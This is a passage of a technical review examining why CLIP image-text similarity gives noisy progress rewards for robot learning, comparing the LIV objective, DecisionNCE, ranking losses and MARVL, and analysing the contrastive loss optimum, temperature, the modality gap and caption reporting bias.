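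The FrankaKitchen data consisted of 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening a microwave or turning on a stove. The Meta-World data came from 50,000 short episodes of random actions, each with a description of what the arm achieved.

### The LIV objective

Let $g$ be the last frame of a video and $l$ its sentence. Let $o_1$ be the first frame of a stretch sampled from the video, and $o$ and $o'$ two neighbouring frames within it. Averaged over a batch of videos, the loss is

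$$
\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-S(o_1,g)\bigr]}_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\,S(o,g)+1-\gamma S(o',g)}\bigr]}_{\text{step}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{(1-\gamma)S(g,l)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g'}\bigl[e^{(1-\gamma)S(g',l)}\bigr]}\right]}_{\text{caption}}
$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity divided by $1-\gamma$, and $g'$ runs over the last frames of all videos in the batch. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $S$ is 50 times the cosine.

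The step term treats similarity to the last frame as a value in the reinforcement learning sense. If every step has a reward of -1, a frame's value should equal the next frame's discounted value minus 1, which makes the exponent zero. The term grows quickly when the next frame is not sufficiently closer to the end, so the loss penalises both plateaus and drops in similarity. Suppose a frame has a cosine of 0.50 with the last frame. The pair it forms with the next frame adds about 1.0 to the average inside the logarithm if the next frame's cosine is 0.53, 4.5 if it stays at 0.50, and 11.9 if it drops to 0.48.

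The start term pulls early frames towards the last one. Without it, the model could shrink the step term, and so reduce the loss, by lowering every similarity equally. The start term prevents this because it grows by exactly as much as the step term shrinks, leaving the loss unchanged.

The caption term applies CLIP's contrastive loss to last frames only. No term compares an intermediate frame with the sentence. The sentence's curve gets its shape indirectly, because the step term orders the frames relative to the last frame and the caption term places the sentence near that frame. When Ma and colleagues first trained LIV on kitchen videos, they also included start and step terms with the sentence in place of $g$, but left these out of fine-tuning.

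### When every video is a still image

Those sentence-based terms have a close mathematical connection to CLIP's loss. Proposition 1 in the LIV paper concerns videos that consist only of the last frame, repeated. Then $o$ and $o'$ are both the last frame, and the exponent in the step term becomes $1 + (1-\gamma)S$. The start and step terms add up to

$$
-(1-\gamma)S(g,l) + \log \mathbb{E}_{g'}\bigl[e^{\,1+(1-\gamma)S(g',l)}\bigr]
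= -\log\frac{e^{(1-\gamma)S(g,l)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g'}\bigl[e^{(1-\gamma)S(g',l)}\bigr]} + 1
$$

The right-hand side is the contrastive loss plus a constant that has no effect on training. The value objective therefore reduces to CLIP's loss when nothing changes in the video.

The proof holds only if the step term averages over the last frames of all videos. If it used only the last frame of the video that belongs to the sentence, the two terms would cancel to a constant and the model would learn nothing.

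CLIP's loss therefore gives intermediate frames no target. When each training pair is a last frame and a sentence, the loss is the same whether a frame of a half-open microwave scores 0.20 or 0.30. That frame's score still changes during training, because one network encodes all the frames, but only as a side effect of changing the last frames' embeddings. The proposition shows that nothing in the loss would correct an uneven curve, though it doesn't prove that the curve will be uneven.

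### Curves in the simulated kitchen

To see how fine-tuning changed the similarity curves, Ma and colleagues averaged the curves from one demonstration of each of the five FrankaKitchen tasks. The fine-tuned models started from LIV, which had already been trained on kitchen videos, rather than from plain CLIP. Before fine-tuning, the curve for similarity to the task sentence was far from the curve for similarity to the last frame.

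Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss made the two curves almost identical, so the last frame and the sentence had nearly the same vector. But the scores of intermediate frames followed uneven trends and varied widely. Fine-tuning with the LIV objective gave near-linear curves that rose throughout and ended close together.

The CLIP-tuned model was trained only to match sentences with finished scenes, which should favour scores that plateau and then jump. Ma and colleagues instead describe irregular scores before the end.

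Another experiment combined CLIP's loss with time-contrastive learning, an older method that gives neighbouring frames similar vectors. The resulting curves still weren't smooth, so adding a loss term that uses time doesn't guarantee smooth curves.

These curves come from the same demonstrations the model was trained on, so their near-linear shape shows what the objective can fit but not how well it works on new attempts. CLIP's loss also uses only the 250 last frames, while LIV's can draw on all 12,500. Training with CLIP's loss on every frame, paired with its sentence, would separate the effect of more images from the effect of their order, but Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison.

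Small-scale fine-tuning also differs from CLIP's original training, which used millions of different captions. With five sentences and batches of 64, about 12 of the other 63 videos in a batch show the same task as any given video. The contrastive loss treats their last frames as mismatches even though the sentence fits them. Both objectives have this flaw, but it makes the CLIP-tuned model an imperfect substitute for a model trained on CLIP's original data.

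### Planning and imitation

For the success rates below, all given as percentages, Ma and colleagues did start from plain CLIP. The planning tests use the same planners as before. In the imitation tests, a small network takes the model's image and sentence vectors as input and learns to copy demonstrated actions, while the model stays fixed.

| Model | Planning, FrankaKitchen | Planning, Meta-World | Imitation, FrankaKitchen | Imitation, Meta-World |
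|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| CLIP tuned with its own loss | 3.2 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| CLIP tuned with the LIV objective | 15.2 | 45.3 | 26.8 or 33.0 | 33.9 or 35.8 |

Training with CLIP's own loss made the model better for planning but worse for imitation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the frames each test uses. Their planners score only the last frame of each candidate plan, and CLIP's loss trains on last frames. An imitating policy must choose an action at every frame, so it performs worse if the vectors for intermediate frames become less orderly.

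Many plans end before the task is finished, so ranking them requires sensible scores for partly finished states. A model trained only on finished scenes has had no training in scoring such states, which may explain the LIV objective's advantage in planning. Smoother curves within a plan can't explain it, because the planners don't use earlier frames.

The imitation results for LIV-tuned models differ between the paper's tables. For FrankaKitchen, one table gives 26.8% and two others give 33.0%. Ma and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 40%, which fits only the 33.0% figure. If 26.8% is correct, the gain over CLIP is 4.8 percentage points, no larger than the reported spread between runs. For Meta-World, the tables give 35.8% and 33.9%. The 35.8% also appears as the result for a model that started from LIV, so 33.9% is probably the right figure for the model that started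 from CLIP. The LIV objective outperforms CLIP's loss under all the reported figures.

Imitation is only a rough measure of the model, however. A network with random weights reached 20.6% in Meta-World, slightly more than CLIP. Tuning that random network with CLIP's loss raised it to 30.8%, compared with 27.8% for the LIV objective. CLIP's loss therefore doesn't always harm imitation, though in these tests it did when the model had already learned something useful or when the dataset was small.

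The planning advantage of LIV tuning also depends on how much the planner searches. When the Meta-World planner searched three times instead of once, the CLIP-tuned model improved to 34.4% and the LIV-tuned model fell to 44.4%, which narrowed the gap from 14.6 points to 10.

### Unfamiliar images or the wrong objective

The planning results partly support Fu and colleagues, who mainly blame unfamiliar simulator images. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, which makes the images more familiar without changing the objective, raised Meta-World success by 12.5 points. Switching to the LIV objective added another 14.6 points. In FrankaKitchen, fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss added only 3.2 points, and switching to the LIV objective added another 12.

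The unevenness appeared even on demonstrations that the model had trained on, which is evidence that the simulator's unfamiliar graphics aren't the whole explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because training with CLIP's loss had made the model familiar with only the last frames of those demonstrations.

Changing only the objective while leaving the simulator unfamiliar is another way to separate the two explanations. *DecisionNCE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) started from CLIP, as LIV had, and used the same real kitchen videos for training. Its loss compares changes between frames instead of single frames. For two frames picked at random from a video, training encourages similarity to the video's sentence to increase more from the earlier frame to the later one than it does in clips of other tasks. Frames near the end are more often the later of the two, so the pull towards the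 sentence increases gradually through the video. A second version of the loss compares the sentence with the direction in which the image vector moves.

Li and colleagues then used the models for planning in FrankaKitchen without training them on simulated images. Success averaged 1.6% with CLIP, 5.4% with LIV, and 10.1% and 12.2% with the two versions of the new loss. The difference between LIV and the new versions is good evidence that the objective matters by itself. The rates are still low compared with the 20% that LIV reached after tuning on the simulator, although the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

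Tying the sentence to the last frame also has a weakness, because a clip may continue after the action is over. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore choose no goal frame in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*. Their loss trains the model so that each frame's similarity to the sentence is closer to that of nearby frames than to that of distant ones. Another term keeps the image vectors changing smoothly.

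The researchers tested the model on videos in which a person or robot performs two opposite actions. Its score rose and fell with the action in the sentence, while they report that the scores from LIV and DecisionNCE did not. In a kitchen video, DecisionNCE's score kept rising after the cupboard was already open. These results come from only three clips, which the researchers chose. The loss depends only on the size of the differences, so a score that fell steadily would satisfy it as well as one that rose. The direction must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably from CLIP's starting weights.

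*VITA* measures value-order correlation on 287 real videos of a robot arm moving objects around a toy kitchen, so simulator graphics can't explain a low score. Plain CLIP's correlation was 0.038, so its score had almost no relation to the order of the frames. Goal-baseline regularization did no better, at 0.029. The plain CLIP result agrees with the handful of expert curves and comes from a much larger test.

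The same comparison includes two networks trained to predict progress from CLIP's fixed vectors, using about 3,000 demonstrations from the same toy kitchens. The network that saw one frame at a time reached a correlation of 0.251, while the one that also had a memory of earlier frames reached 0.773. A new objective and familiar images together produced only a modest improvement when the network saw one frame at a time. The gain from memory is harder to interpret because a network with memory can raise this correlation just by counting frames.

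*RoboCLIP* (2023) supports the same conclusion with results from FrankaKitchen. Ordinary CLIP gave no useful signal for pretraining a robot, but a model trained on captioned videos did, even though the simulator was a poor match for both models' training data. However, that signal came from comparing the robot's behaviour with a demonstration video, so the result provides little evidence about scores based on a sentence.

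### Ranking frames from the agent's own attempts

Fu and colleagues correct the score while the agent is learning. They keep the image and text encoders fixed and add a small network after each one. These networks learn from a ranking loss,

$$
\ell(o^+, o^-) = \max\bigl(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\bigr)
$$

where $r$ is the adjusted similarity, $o^+$ is the frame that should score higher, and the margin $\delta$ is 0.1. If the better frame scores 0.28 and the worse one 0.24, the loss is 0.06. It reaches zero only when the gap is at least 0.1.

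Before the agent's first success, the method ranks frames higher if their image vectors are closer to that of a goal picture. After that, frames from successful attempts should rank above frames from failures, and within a successful attempt, each frame should rank above the one ten steps earlier.

The comparison between successes and failures cannot always be satisfied. A successful attempt and a failed one can begin with the same image, but the loss still requires a gap of 0.1 between their first frames. The ranking within successful attempts doesn't have this problem.

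Agents using both relay training and the ranking loss solved the ten Meta-World tasks in 76% of runs, compared with 54% for relay training alone. The success rate rose from 0 to 80% for pushing a puck to a target and from 40 to 80% for opening a drawer, but stayed at zero for picking up a puck and for inserting a peg. When the goal position changed between attempts, the success rate rose less, from 57.4 to 64.6%.

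The method also worked with plain CLIP in place of LIV, raising the average from 38% to 70%. Part of that increase must come from relay training, which the CLIP baseline lacked.

These results show that the fixed vectors contain enough information for a small network to produce a more useful reward, at least when it trains on a single task. They can't show whether Fu and colleagues are right about unfamiliar images, because training with the ranking loss uses simulated images and teaches their order at the same time.

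*Video-Language Critic* adds a ranking term to the contrastive loss for a model that starts from CLIP and takes whole videos as input. The term penalises any drop in the score during a successful attempt but, unlike the losses that require an increase, permits plateaus. On four harder Meta-World tasks that the model had not trained on, agents that received its score along with a sparse reward succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 63% with LIV and 42% with the sparse reward alone.

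### Projecting onto the direction from start to goal

MARVL, a 2026 method by Zhou and colleagues, combines light retraining with a filter. The retraining is meant to reduce the effect of camera viewpoint, since they found that CLIP's vectors for Meta-World images cluster by viewpoint more than by task. Using 500 images of simulated scenes from several angles, they train one encoder for the scene and another for the viewpoint. A decoder learns to rebuild an image from the scene vector of one picture and the viewpoint vector of another, which separates the two kinds of information. A contrastive loss keeps the scene vectors aligned with CLIP's text vectors, and the reward uses only the scene encoder.

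The filter needs an image of the start and an image of the goal. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference between their vectors. The current frame's vector is then the start vector plus $c_t\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{n}_t$, where $c_t$ is its position along the line from start to goal and $\mathbf{n}_t$ is everything at right angles to that line. The filter replaces it with

$$
\mathbf{e}'_t = \mathbf{e}_{\text{start}} + c_t\,\mathbf{d} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{n}_t
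$$

The experiments set $\alpha = 0.8$, so the component perpendicular to the line keeps a fifth of its length. This line joins two images from the task, whereas goal-baseline regularization uses the same kind of projection along a line between two sentences. Zhou and colleagues also divide each task into stages with their own sentences and goal images, because a robot may have to move away from the final goal before it can reach it.

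On expert trajectories, the filtered score rises steadily, unlike the raw CLIP score. This is partly by construction, because $c_t$ is always 0 at the start image and 1 at the goal image. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the filtered reward increases with progress, but they assume that $c_t$ increases with progress on average and that the direction from start to goal matches the sentence well enough. The proof therefore shows that the filter can remove noise around an assumed trend.

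The last step is a noise threshold. Zhou and colleagues collect scores during the agent's first 10,000 steps and set the threshold $\theta$ so that 97% of them fall below it. The reward is $1/(1+e^{-100(s-\theta)})$, where $s$ is the filtered score. A frame 0.05 below the threshold gets a reward of less than 0.01, and a frame 0.02 above it gets 0.88. This removes small rewards for irrelevant movements by flattening the low end of the curve, so within each stage the reward can, by design, stay flat and then jump.

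Agents also received the sparse reward for success. On eight Meta-World tasks, they learned faster and succeeded more often than agents using LIV or Fu and colleagues' method. They matched agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and did better at pushing and at opening a door. MARVL had more information than the other methods in this comparison because it had a goal image for every stage.

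Removing either the projection or the stages made agents take longer to learn, but they reached the same final success rate. Removing the threshold made training less stable, and performance on the button task collapsed. In a second simulator with a different robot arm, agents did well with the retrained encoder and much worse with the original one, even though the retraining had used only Meta-World images.

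## Why a contrastive caption loss need not track progress

If CLIP's original training had reached the known optimum of its contrastive loss, the CLIP score would measure how well the sentence serves as a caption for the frame. That fit can stay the same while a robot makes progress.

### The loss and its optimum

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on a matching task. Each batch contains $N$ images and their $N$ captions. For every caption, the model has to pick out the right image, and for every image the right caption. The wrong candidates are called negatives. If $s_{ik}$ is the CLIP score of image $i$ with caption $k$, the loss is

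$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}\right]
$$

Each fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct match. The first compares all the images with one caption, and the second compares all the captions with one image. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in score affects these probabilities.

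A reward curve compares many frames with one sentence, so the first fraction is the more relevant one. Its optimum comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who introduced this type of loss under the name InfoNCE. Take a caption $l$ and $N$ images. One image comes from the distribution of images that have this caption, $p(o \mid l)$, and the rest come from the distribution of all images, $p(o)$. If image $i$ is the match, the probability of drawing this particular set is $p(o_i \mid l)$ times the product of $p(o_j)$ over the other images. Dividing by the product of $p(o_j)$ over all the images gives

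$$
P(\text{image } i \text{ is the match}) = \frac{p(o_i \mid l)/p(o_i)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid l)/p(o_j)}
$$

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. That requires $e^{s/\tau}$ to be proportional to $p(o \mid l)/p(o)$, which by Bayes' rule equals $p(l \mid o)/p(l)$. Taking logarithms,

$$
\frac{s(o,l)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(l \mid o)}{p(l)} + C
$$

Apart from $C$, the right-hand side is the log of how many times more likely the caption is with this image than in general. The number of negatives does not affect this optimum.

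Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that matching in one direction lets the constant differ between captions. This is harmless for a reward curve, which uses the same caption throughout. Matching only in the other direction would let the constant differ between images, so the curve could have any shape. CLIP's loss uses both directions, and Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state that its optimum has a single constant for all pairs.

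For two frames from the same attempt, both the constant and the caption's overall frequency cancel:

$$
s(o_2,l) - s(o_1,l) = \tau \log\frac{p(l \mid o_2)}{p(l \mid o_1)}
$$

At a temperature of 0.01, each doubling of the caption's probability adds about 0.007 to the ideal score. The formula does not include the number of steps left in the task.

### An invented drawer

Suppose people write captions for photographs of a drawer at five stages of opening. The chance that a caption contains "open drawer" is 0.02 for a closed drawer, 0.5 for a fully open one, and 0.05 across the whole collection. These probabilities are invented. The table shows the ideal score at a temperature of 0.01, without the constant. The last column assumes each frame also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

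| Drawer open | Chance of "open drawer" | Ratio to base rate | Ideal score | Chance of scoring above the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.009 | |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.009 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.6 | −0.005 | 61% |
| 75% | 0.20 | 4 | 0.014 | 91% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 10 | 0.023 | 74% |

The score rises by 0.004 while the robot opens the first half of the drawer and by 0.028 while it opens the second half. Noise of 0.01 hides the first rise almost completely. Even if the model had learned the captions perfectly, its score would give an agent little guidance until the drawer was more than half open.

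Noise of this size is plausible, since turning Penzel and Denzler's model frog by about six degrees could change the score by as much.

*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) shows that minimising a contrastive loss essentially amounts to finding approximately sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to some question and may drop the rest. For CLIP, the question is which caption goes with which image. If images of a closed drawer and a quarter-open drawer are paired with the same captions at the same frequencies, an image encoder can give them the same vector without increasing the loss. It may still give them different vectors, because the loss doesn't require it to discard anything.

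The plateau in this example comes from the invented probabilities. If the chance of "open drawer" were 0.02, 0.045, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.50 at the five stages, it would grow by roughly the same factor each time, and the ideal score would rise in a nearly straight line. Because the score depends on the logarithm of the probability, going from 0.0002 to 0.002 raises it by 0.023, as much as going from 0.05 to 0.5. The ideal score can therefore give a useful progress curve even if few people mention a slightly open drawer, as long as their number grows steadily with the opening.

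However, a real model is unlikely to learn such small probabilities accurately. If the collection had 400 photographs of slightly open drawers and the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 of their captions, the expected number of captions containing it would be 0.08. The goal sentence may also never have appeared as a caption, in which case the model has to score it by its similarity to other captions.

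### The same loss with other pairs

Contrastive losses can produce a score that tracks progress if the training pairs contain information about time. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals designed a contrastive loss to match the present of a sequence with its future, for example in recorded speech. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) applies the loss to reinforcement learning by pairing each state with later states, with more weight on nearer ones.

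A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose that a robot reaches the goal after $k$ more steps and then stays there, and that each further step into the future has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. The goal's share of the weighted future is

$$
(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma^t = \gamma^k
$$

The optimum is again the log of a probability ratio, so the ideal score divided by temperature is $k\log\gamma$ plus a constant. Because $\log\gamma$ is negative, the score rises by the same amount with every step towards the goal. Under these assumptions, the ideal score follows a straight line, whereas the same loss produced a plateau in the invented drawer example.

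Yang and colleagues also trained their progress model contrastively, using short video clips without captions. The scene in each clip had to keep changing and not immediately return to an earlier state. The problem with CLIP's training is therefore that it pairs single images with captions, not that it is contrastive. This fits Proposition 1 of the LIV paper, in which a progress objective reduces to CLIP's loss when nothing moves in the video.

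### When a larger gap stops lowering the loss

The optimum applies to training with unlimited data and a network that can represent any score. In practice, the loss can become very small long before the model learns fine distinctions.

Training also adjusts the temperature. Radford and colleagues, who used batches of 32,768 pairs, started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) lists a final temperature of 0.01 for two released models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, so both ended at the limit.

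Suppose that a caption's own image scores higher than every other image in the batch by the same gap $\Delta$. The loss for that caption then has a simple form, which *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses to study how temperature affects training:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \log\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}\bigr)
$$

The table applies it to CLIP's batch size and final temperature. The last column shows how fast the loss falls as the matching pair's score rises, which measures how strongly the loss pulls the pair together.

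| Gap | Loss | Probability given to the right image | Pull on the matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.40 | 0.003% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 5.40 | 0.5% | 99.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 40% | 60 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.00007 | 99.99% | 0.007 |

Once the gap reaches 0.15, widening it further barely lowers the loss. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same gap would give a loss of 8.25. The low final temperature therefore lets the model solve the matching task with small differences between cosines, which helps explain why the CLIP score moves in a narrow range.

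Most images in a random batch don't show a drawer, so the model can usually match the caption "open drawer" to its image just by finding the one with a drawer. If one image in a million showed a half-open drawer, about 3% of batches of 32,768 images would include one. In the other 97%, the model could reach a low loss on this caption without distinguishing half-open drawers from open ones.

### When a similar image is in the batch

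Batches that contain a half-open drawer are rare but have a large effect, because a low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the loss on the most similar negatives. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that the push on a negative with similarity $s$ is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, and that the pushes on all negatives add up to the pull on the matching pair.

For example, suppose the caption scores 0.30 with its own image, 0.28 with an image of a half-open drawer and 0.15 with every other image. The half-open drawer image receives 93% of the total push away from the caption, and the loss is 0.136, compared with 0.010 without that image. CLIP's loss can therefore teach the model to separate the two drawers if such batches occur often enough, but close negatives are rare, so the learning is slow.

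Even with these batches, the model doesn't learn how far each drawer is from the goal. Wang and Liu note that exchanging two negatives leaves the loss unchanged. If a closed drawer scores 0.20 with the caption and a half-open one scores 0.25, swapping the two scores gives the same loss for that caption. Any order between them has to come from other pairs, where photographs of half-open drawers have captions resembling "open drawer" more often than photographs of closed drawers do. Over the whole training set, those pairs produce the probabilities in the ideal score.

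The loss can also push an image away from a caption that fits it. For example, an image of a half-open drawer may fit "open drawer" even if it came with a different caption. Wang and Liu found that low temperatures make this problem worse. A model trained on small photographs at a temperature of 0.07 spread its vectors more evenly than one trained at 0.2, which kept similar images closer together. Wang and Liu compared images with other images, so the result may not fully apply to captions, but CLIP's final temperature is lower than either value.

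### The modality gap

The modality gap is the separation between CLIP's image vectors and sentence vectors. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described it. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart, in a space where every individual vector has length 1. Pairs of photographs had an average cosine of 0.47 in the final layer of CLIP's image encoder, compared with about 0.3 for a photograph and its own caption.

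The gap explains why scores are low, but not why a curve would be flat. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of a frame, $\mathbf{m}$ the average vector of many images, and $\mathbf{l}$ the vector of the goal sentence. Then

$$
\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{l} = \mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{l} + (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{l}
$$

The first term is the same for every frame, so the separation between the two averages moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Only the second term can change the score from one frame to another.

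Researchers disagree about the origin of the gap:

- Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which place the outputs of the two encoders in different narrow cones. In their account, contrastive training then preserves the separation, at a distance that depends on the temperature.
- *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) blames contrastive training itself, because a gap remained in an idealised experiment that removed the other suspected causes. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) proposes a mechanism. All the negatives for a caption are images, so the model can reduce its similarity to them by moving images and captions apart as groups.
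- Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, point to the fact that an image contains much more information than its caption. They found that a gap emerged even in models that started without one.
- Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the loss tends to close the gap if the encoders can use the whole space. In their account, the gap remains because images and captions collapse into different lower-dimensional parts of it, and matching pairs then can't align perfectly.

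These explanations may differ partly because they address different settings. Yi and colleagues analyse the end point of ideal training, while the others mostly examine what real training produces. There is wider agreement about temperature. *TeMo* (2026), a paper on adjusting the temperature for each pair, says that a high temperature can eliminate the gap and a low one widens it.

The gap's effect on performance is also mixed. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with a larger gap were slightly better at image recognition and retrieval, but mainly because bigger models tended to have both larger gaps and better performance. After they controlled for such factors, models with a smaller gap performed better. Shifting the vectors to close the gap after training did not consistently improve performance. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) similarly concludes that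 the gap has no single consequence or remedy across tasks.

The gap could contribute to fluctuations in the score. Schrodi and colleagues found that a few of the vector's entries account for most of the gap, and that these entries vary a lot within one type of data and hardly at all within the other. If such an entry is large and nearly constant for sentences but varies between images, it would raise or lower the score from frame to frame by almost the same amount for any sentence. Comparing the goal with a second sentence, as in goal-baseline regularization, should cancel this effect. However, that adjustment did not improve the score's correlation with time in the toy-kitchen videos that *VITA* used, so this is probably not the main problem there.

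### What one cosine can represent

Uesaka and colleagues show that a model that compares two vectors can't, in general, reach the ideal score. The ideal scores form a table with one row per image and one column per caption. With vectors of 512 numbers, the model can only produce tables of rank 513 or less, so every row is a weighted mixture of the same 513 or fewer basic rows. The true relations between hundreds of millions of images and captions are probably more complicated, in which case some scores must be wrong.

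This limit applies to the whole table and doesn't prevent a good curve for one sentence. An encoder could place the frames of an opening drawer along a path that turns steadily towards the vector for "open drawer", and two dimensions would be enough. The theorem also doesn't identify which scores the limit will affect. When Uesaka and colleagues replaced the single vectors with a richer representation that avoids the limit, the gain was small. The average accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the image vectors rose from 67.0% to at most 69.0% with 3 million pairs, and from 77.9% to at most 79.1% with 12 million.

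*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) proves a stronger result about the content of sentences. No joint image-text space of the kind CLIP uses can correctly represent basic image content together with any one of attribute binding (which attribute belongs to which object), object location or negation. The proof begins by showing that the vector for an image of two objects has to be a weighted sum of the vectors for each object alone. If attributes add in the same way, an open drawer beside a closed door and a closed drawer beside an open door are built from the same vectors, and the sum doesn't record which object is open.

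The result about spatial relations may matter most for robot tasks. If the caption is "The green cube is in the hole", the cube and the hole are both visible from the start, and success depends entirely on their spatial relation. A score that mainly reflects which objects are present would be high from the first frame and have little room to rise.

The proof requires the conditions to hold for every combination of objects and attributes in an idealised world, so it doesn't show that CLIP must fail on a particular cube. It also covers only the comparison of one image vector with one text vector. Kang and colleagues kept CLIP's separate vectors for image patches and words, compared every patch with every word, and trained a small network on the results. Their method did better than ordinary CLIP-style scoring on many benchmarks.

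Other studies suggest that geometry is only part of the explanation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes failures on negation to the use of single vectors and to the rarity of negated captions in the training data. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) finds that image vectors from current models can be ranked by continuous attributes. The loss may therefore leave intermediate states in a usable order even though the goal sentence's vector isn't aligned with that order. *STATUS Bench* (Inoue, 2025) reports that leading vision-language models still struggled with subtle differences in object state, such as open versus closed.

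### Which patterns the argument explains

If CLIP were close to its optimum, the score would stay flat where the caption probabilities stayed the same and jump where they changed quickly. Its full range would be narrow, 0.032 for the invented drawer. The score could also fall after the moment that best fit the caption, for example if the robot pulled the drawer right out of the cabinet and people stopped calling it an open drawer.

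The optimum is a mathematical result, but applying it to robot trajectories is an inference. No published study appears to have estimated caption probabilities along a robot's trajectory and compared them with the CLIP score. In the closest experiment, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned with CLIP's loss and got irregular curves instead of a plateau and a jump.

The published curves for plain CLIP don't clearly show the predicted shape either. With the invented probabilities, the rise of 0.028 over the second half of the drawer's movement should stand out against noise of 0.01, but Wang et al. and Luu et al. describe only noisy curves for their drawer task. Either the real caption probabilities change less than the invented ones, or CLIP is far from its optimum on those images.

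Most spurious fluctuations need another explanation. A shadow that wouldn't change people's captions doesn't change the ideal score, so if it changes the CLIP score, the model is not at the optimum. Loss of detail in the image encoder and accidental associations in the training data could cause this. Fei and colleagues also found fluctuating curves when they measured progress by comparing pixels, without any text, so captions can't be the only cause.

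Viewpoint is a less clear case. If people usually photograph open drawers from above, a high camera angle is evidence that the caption mentions an open drawer, so even the ideal score would rise as the camera moved up. That rise would be correct for predicting captions, even though it wouldn't reflect any progress by the robot.

Simulated images raise a different problem, because the result that Ryu and colleagues prove determines the ideal score only for images that can occur in the training distribution. Web images include some computer graphics, but probably very few frames of a Sawyer arm beside a plain cabinet, and none in which the arm is transparent. For such frames, the optimum barely constrains the score, which then depends on how the network generalises.

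## What captions mention and what CLIP's features record

Captions can explain CLIP's poor reward curves only if people seldom describe half-finished states and CLIP has trouble telling those states apart. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on captions, photographs and single video frames. Because these tests don't produce reward curves, they can make the explanation more or less plausible, but they can't show that it accounts for the curve of any particular robot task.

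### What people leave out of captions

Reporting bias is people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious or unremarkable. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in the picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit to rules of conversation, such as giving no more information than the listener needs.

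Researchers searched four image-text datasets for words that express position, number, negation or time. They then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to estimate how many captions used those words to describe the image.

| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
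| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are models that answer questions about images. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION-2B's roughly 2 billion captions. By comparison, 0.2% is rare, but it is still about 4 million captions.

People can describe relations in time when asked. Kamath and colleagues had workers caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, 2 captions described a relation in time, compared with 44 under instructions that asked for one. Requiring longer captions was not enough, since none of the 50 captions of at least 50 words mentioned time.

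Nobody appears to have counted how often captions describe an action's intermediate states. The only time words in Kamath and colleagues' search were "before" and "after", so it would not have matched phrases like "half-open drawer" or "partly sliced loaf". The search also left out the position word "in", which the goal sentence "The green cube is in the hole" depends on. The LAION figures apply directly to OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but only by analogy to OpenAI's model, whose training captions are not public.

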